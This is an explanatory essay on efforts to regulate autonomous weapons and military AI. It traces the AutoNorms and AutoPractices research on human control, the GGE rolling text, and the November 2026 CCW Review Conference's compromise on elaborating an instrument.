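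China supports a ban on autonomous weapons, but the definition it proposed in 2018 would exclude air defence systems whose operators can abort an attack. To qualify, a weapon would have to be lethal, act without human control throughout its task, be impossible to stop, kill regardless of the circumstances and learn in ways that exceed human expectations.

States that defend existing weapons often reply that these weapons have human operators. The British government told Parliament in 2014 that a person had to authorise every weapons release, even with the Phalanx. This answer is weak because a person also authorised the launch in the Tornado case. The American claim that these systems are examples of good practice is harder to dismiss, because militaries have long experience with them and have corrected some faults. But the *Vincennes* used the Aegis, so that system's record needs examination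 before anyone treats it as a model.

The United States also argued in 2018 that autonomy could make force more precise and so help militaries obey humanitarian law. Bode and Huelss call this speculative, especially in cities, where software would have to tell civilians from combatants. The argument is less speculative in missile defence, where the Patriots in Iraq successfully engaged at least eight of the nine ballistic missiles. But precision does not help when the target is wrong, as it was when a Patriot crew aimed at the Tornado and destroyed it.

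Practice can create norms, but the use of air defence systems, like the drone strikes, hardly meets the two tests for creating binding law without a treaty. Customary international law requires consistent practice and legal belief. At least 89 states operate these systems, but outsiders cannot tell whether they use them in the same way. Evidence of legal belief is even scarcer, because militaries seldom explain these practices publicly, let alone in legal terms. The United States hardly states a legal rule when it calls "appropriate human judgement" a flexible term whose meaning depends on the context.

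States can still loosen existing law through their practice. Bode and Huelss point out that states using drones stretched legal terms such as "imminence", which made the use of force easier to justify.

### A treaty without the main military powers

The recommendations became more definite in these years. Bode and Watts wanted states to open their use of existing weapons to scrutiny, and called for studies of others, such as counter-drone systems. They also wanted international law to set conditions for human control. An operator would have to understand how the system selects targets and what its weaknesses are, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the system's choice and stop the attack. Bode and Watts again urged regulation in a follow-up study, *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*. The AutoNorms team also submitted a contribution to the GGE's chair in 2021.

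The conditions are far more specific than the 2017 call for monitoring, but they would be hard to apply to existing weapons. An operator can hardly question the choice of target in six seconds, so a strict rule might forbid the automatic mode of guns that protect ships from missiles. Bode and Watts argue that clear limits would help militaries, which also want control over their weapons. They do not explain in their recommendations how a ship should defend itself against an attack too fast for a person to judge.

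In 2023 Bode and four colleagues, including Huelss and Watts, argued outright that states needed to adopt legal norms on autonomous weapons. They compared China, Russia and the United States and found all three sceptical of regulation. Russia and the United States opposed binding rules, and China's narrow definition would leave most weapons outside its proposed ban. The team thought competition between the three countries made agreement in the GGE unlikely.

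They therefore looked for other ways to make law. The UN General Assembly can start negotiations by a two-thirds vote, as it did for the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty and the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Alternatively, a group of states could negotiate separately, as others had done for landmines and cluster munitions. States from the Global South might take the lead.

The call for law is consistent with Huelss and Bode's doubts about the talks, because they doubted a forum in which the main developers have a veto and existing weapons receive little attention, but did not reject legal rules. Without such rules, militaries would continue to set the standard themselves. The 2023 article also offers a way around the veto, which the 2017 and 2018 texts did not.

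But if military practice creates norms, a treaty without China, Russia and the United States would miss much of the most important practice. The team concede that these states are unlikely to join, but they expect a treaty to stigmatise autonomous weapons anyway, as supporters of the nuclear ban hope it will stigmatise nuclear arms. Such stigma is plausible for weapons that target people, but less so for those that shoot down missiles.

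Although the team call for legal norms, they allow that new rules might take the form of a political declaration or a guide to best practice, neither of which would be binding. They also cite the Red Cross proposal to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and to limit what others can target and where and for how long they can be used. Air defence systems already work within limits like these, but Bode and Watts found that this did not ensure that an operator could judge a target. A treaty would also have to specify what the operator must know and be able to do.

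Since 1987, American law has required an "affirmative human decision" before a ballistic missile defence system uses lethal force, but nobody has defined the phrase. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist, worked on the Patriot for the US Army. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), a report from the think tank CNAS, he concluded that the military could meet the requirement with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

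## 2024 to 2026: recommendations for military practice while the UN talks continue

In April 2025, the AutoNorms team argued to the UN Secretary-General that software can reduce an operator to Hawley's "warm body" without firing a weapon itself. The General Assembly had asked for views on military AI outside autonomous weapons. Five team members, including Huelss and Bode, wrote the response, *Submission pursuant to A/RES/79/239*. It deals with decision support systems, software that analyses data or recommends actions, including what to target, to people who make the final decision.

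The team criticises the GGE for considering only the "tail-end" of targeting, when a weapon selects and attacks a target. By then, software such as the SKYNET surveillance programme may already have influenced whose phone analysts watch and which building they put on a list.

The criticism is slightly unfair to the GGE, because its mandate covers only autonomous weapons. The UN discusses other military AI separately, but in June 2026 that discussion still consisted of "informal exchanges", while the GGE already had a draft instrument.

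The team prefer to ask about human agency, which they define as a person's capacity to understand a system and its effects, deliberate and decide in time, and act responsibly. Naming the person who decides can satisfy a rule on control, but a rule on agency would also require checking whether that person was able to decide well.

### How an approval becomes nominal

The following example uses invented figures. Software recommends 100 buildings as targets during a shift, and ten of the recommendations are wrong. A single operator has one minute to approve or reject each recommendation, but a proper check against other intelligence takes ten minutes.

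The operator has 100 minutes, enough to check ten buildings. If the operator picks those ten at random, the checks will on average catch one of the ten mistakes. The other nine will get through unless they look wrong at a glance. Checking every building would take 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours.

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and miss its errors, makes this worse. Operators learn that the software is usually right, so they can usually approve its output unchecked without consequence. The AutoNorms team warns that people may trust a system too much even when they know it can fail, and that pressure to act quickly strengthens this tendency. Software that recommends a particular action also narrows the options a person considers.

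The operator may also lack information. Suppose the screen shows a building and a confidence score, but not the phone records behind them. If the phone changed hands last week, the operator could not find this out, even with an hour to check.

A military that fixes only one of these problems will achieve little, because an operator with more time still cannot see hidden data, and a better display does not help an operator who has stopped looking at it. The software is not an autonomous weapon, because the operator always has the final say, but the team argue that perfunctory "box-checking" by the operator is comparable in practice to letting the software act autonomously.

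The example shows how control can become nominal, but the team give no figures on how often this happens. They also accept that some systems give people more opportunity to exercise agency. Analysts make mistakes without software too, so a fair test would compare their errors with and without it.

### Three proposals to states

The team made three proposals in the submission:

- States should recognise that the way they design and use decision support systems helps to set the standard for acceptable human oversight. The General Assembly's disarmament committee should concentrate on these systems in its debate on military AI.
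- States and others should map both good and problematic practices, from a system's development to the review after its use.
- States should develop guidance and regulation together with academics, civil society and international organisations, while a separate process builds operational standards from below.

This recommendation is more practical than the 2017 call for monitoring, because the team name a forum and specify what to record. The mapping would be the most valuable part and the hardest to obtain. The team do not explain why a government would report its own problematic practices, which would give evidence to its critics and intelligence to its enemies.

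### The AutoPractices project

The team were already working on bottom-up standards through AutoPractices, a project funded by the European Research Council that ran from June 2024 to December 2025. Bode led the project, and Huelss was on the research team. Anna Nadibaidze, a researcher at the University of Southern Denmark, prepared the project's two main publications with Bode, using contributions from the other members.

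They began by asking open questions in an online survey and individual interviews, then grouped the answers by theme and discussed a draft with participants at two workshops in May and June 2025. By July, 47 people had taken part in a personal capacity, including lawyers, academics, campaigners, industry experts and current and former military personnel. The team chose not to publish how many came from each group, so readers cannot tell how much of the advice comes from people who have used such systems in service.

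Nadibaidze (2025), in *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up*, a map of practices published that September, arranged the answers under eight themes:

1. AI systems should not replace human decisions, especially on the use of force.
2. People must be able to intervene throughout a system's life.
3. Users and developers should exchange feedback, including after deployment.
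4. Training should include political leaders and engineers as well as operators.
5. People must keep asking whether a system is politically, legally and ethically suitable.
6. Testing should be extensive and continuous.
7. People must remain accountable and responsible.
8. Risk assessments should be detailed and fit the circumstances.

One participant suggested contracts that would let a military demand changes at no charge if a system's performance drifted and reduced human control. Another favoured limits on speed except when the situation was "absolutely time critical", as in defence against a fast incoming threat. That exception covers the air defence systems in which Bode and Watts had found human control weakest.

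The final toolkit, AutoPractices' *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), appeared in January. It contains 54 practices from 49 participants, grouped by nine stages of a system's life. The table applies some of the main practices to the operator in the example.

| Stage | Measure | What it could change for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Before development | Political and military leaders limit where, for how long and against which targets people may use the system | Fewer recommendations come from situations the software handles badly |
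| Design | Designers display the data that led to a target and offer several courses of action | The operator can see that a recommendation depends on one phone |
| Purchase and testing | Independent experts test the system with its users instead of relying on the seller's claims | The military learns before deployment that a minute is too short |
| Training | Operators practise questioning outputs and responding to failures | The operator looks for mistakes |
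| Use | Commanders slow the pace or assign several people to review a target, and staff log the process | More than ten recommendations receive a proper check |
| After use | Military, legal and technical experts review the results and can pause or withdraw the system | Missed errors lead to changes |

Eleven of the 54 practices apply before development begins, and only six apply to command and use in the field. The emphasis on the earlier stage makes sense because an operator cannot change how a system displays information during an attack.

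The toolkit's main weakness is that it sets no thresholds. It calls for "appropriate" documentation and intervention but does not specify how long an operator needs or how many errors are too many, so a military could claim to follow it while giving its operators one minute per target. Nadibaidze and Bode deliberately left such details to each organisation because militaries differ in their resources and weapons.

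There is also little evidence of what the toolkit achieves. The team developed it through surveys, interviews and workshops rather than a trial with a military unit. They name no military that has adopted it, though they point out that defence organisations already apply many of the practices to other systems. A military could test the toolkit by planting known errors among a system's recommendations and comparing how many operators catch with and without the new measures.

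In June 2026 Bode presented part of the toolkit at the UN's informal exchanges in Geneva. In *The Life Cycle of AI in the Military Domain (Part 2)*, Bode (2026) recommended channels for operators to send feedback to developers and challenge a system's outputs. She also said operators should be able to cross-check those outputs against other intelligence, which would help them keep their skills. She wanted consistent records so that knowledge and concerns would be passed along the chain of command. Bode conceded that these measures depend on an organisation that welcomes feedback. She did not mention any military that had adopted the toolkit.

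### What the GGE's text says about human control

Bode also found support for her approach in the rolling text, the GGE's working draft of elements for a possible international instrument. The draft listed measures to implement human judgement and control. Bode thought these measures seemed meant to stop control from becoming nominal, although this purpose was not written in the draft.

The draft would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict others, which its supporters called a "two-tier" approach in a joint paper to the CCW (2025). Its central phrase was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". During the GGE's last session, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to keep two of the concrete measures: an assurance that only a human can change a weapon's target and mission parameters, and the ability to deactivate the weapon.

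The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), also covered some weapons states already owned. States could keep autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, but only for training and for developing countermeasures. They would have to keep as few as possible and destroy them when they were no longer needed.

This would probably change little for the older systems that Bode and Huelss want states to examine. A government that considers its air defences lawful would not put them in the forbidden category. The text does not cover decision support systems, because it deals with weapons that act without human intervention.

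Before the March 2026 session, the chair restored the word "identify" before "select and engage" in the definition of an autonomous weapon, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. Some feared that this would exclude weapons that do not identify targets themselves, so the chair added a paragraph to address the concern.

The final text of September 2026 was weaker. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text still affirmed the need for human judgement and control to comply with the law, but that states including Russia and the United States had insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The text no longer referred to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability.

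These cuts removed much of what would make human control real. An operator may be able to stop a weapon, but has little reason to do so without being able to tell that it has selected the wrong target. Much of the toolkit deals with design for the same reason.

States also disagree about whether the remaining words add anything to the law. Turkey joined the consensus on the report but said that references to control "do not establish new legal standards", according to a United Nations transcript. Turkey added that these references did not require constant direct control and that the work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

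### The November 2026 conference

The CCW's Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the text. The UN General Assembly had already urged the members to complete it with a view to future negotiations. By September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating. Of these, 70 were CCW members, a majority of the convention's 128 parties.

During the conference, Stop Killer Robots raised its count of supporting states in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST describes the same 98 states more cautiously as "supporting or open to" negotiating one, so the higher count does not mean that 98 governments were ready to insist on a treaty.

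JURIST and Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, report the following positions:

- Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for a binding protocol.
- France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, while Germany supported an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol.
- The United States proposed five more years of talks on voluntary guidelines.
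- Russia argued that existing humanitarian law was enough. It objected to the agenda, blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union.
- Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules, according to two EU diplomats who spoke to Politico.

Delegates got around Russia's veto on formal sessions by talking informally. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their demands in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. At 4:30 on Saturday morning, negotiators announced a compromise that stopped short of an agreement to negotiate a treaty. The GGE will "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

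Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward". It is a step forward in one respect, because the GGE previously had to formulate elements and must now elaborate an instrument. But Russia and the United States will still have a veto in 2028.

### The case for binding law

Campaigners had wanted much more. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), supported by the UN Secretary-General and the Pope, asked for binding rules within a year. In its working paper for the GGE's last session, the ICRC (2026) proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. Under the proposal, other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and not civilian objects that an enemy has put to military use.

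Part of this case is ethical. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, told NPR that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm crosses "a moral red line", which better technology cannot fix. The toolkit cannot resolve this objection because it is meant to improve how people use AI systems and leaves open whether some weapons should exist at all.

In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control. The rolling text required control but did not make clear that weapons without it were forbidden.

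Stop Killer Robots objected to the legal status of the measures. One part of the rolling text introduced them as steps that states would take "in addition to their legal obligations". In *Box IV* (2026), its March statement to the GGE, the campaign asked delegates to delete those words and make the measures legal requirements. Laura Nolan, a member of the campaign, also doubted that arms makers would restrain themselves, saying in KSL's *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags* that "we do not generally trust industries to self-regulate".

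A treaty on autonomous weapons would not address much of the present harm. NPR describes the drones killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza as semi-autonomous, with people still controlling them remotely. The UN attributed 80 per cent of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026 to drones. The toolkit may be more relevant than the GGE's text to weapons like these and to the software that recommends their targets.

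### Whether good practice can replace law

Voluntary practice can restrain a military where restraint serves its own interests. Independent testing, better displays and honest reports of faults help air forces avoid hitting friendly aircraft and help ministries avoid buying software that fails. A military can adopt these measures without waiting for Russia to agree, and revise them as the technology changes.

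A military has much less incentive to use a safeguard that slows it down. If ten minutes of checking lets a target escape, a commander who wants to win has a reason to skip the check, particularly if the enemy does not check either. Nadibaidze and Bode acknowledge in the toolkit that organisations which prize speed may overlook important practices. On Huelss and Bode's own theory, procedural norms that favour speed would also influence which voluntary safeguards a military kept. Meanwhile, demand for autonomy is growing, and the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026.

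A treaty would not remove the temptation, and states might break it in a major war, as they broke the rules on submarines. But it would apply the same limits to every member, so a military that slowed down could expect some of its rivals to do the same. It would also give courts and other governments a standard for judging violations. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a military follows voluntary practices.

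The AutoPractices team describe their approach as complementary to international initiatives and warn readers not to confuse best practices with legal obligations. Opponents of a treaty could still use the toolkit as a substitute for law. A government that prefers voluntary guidelines, as the United States does, could endorse the toolkit, adopt its least demanding measures and argue that new law was unnecessary.

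The toolkit could also make a treaty more precise, since "context-appropriate human judgement and control" gives an officer very little guidance. States could require practices that inspectors or courts can check, such as independent testing and records that connect each attack to the people responsible. The GGE could write these requirements into the instrument it has to develop by 2028, but Russia and the United States would first have to accept the references to design and traceability that they helped to remove in September.
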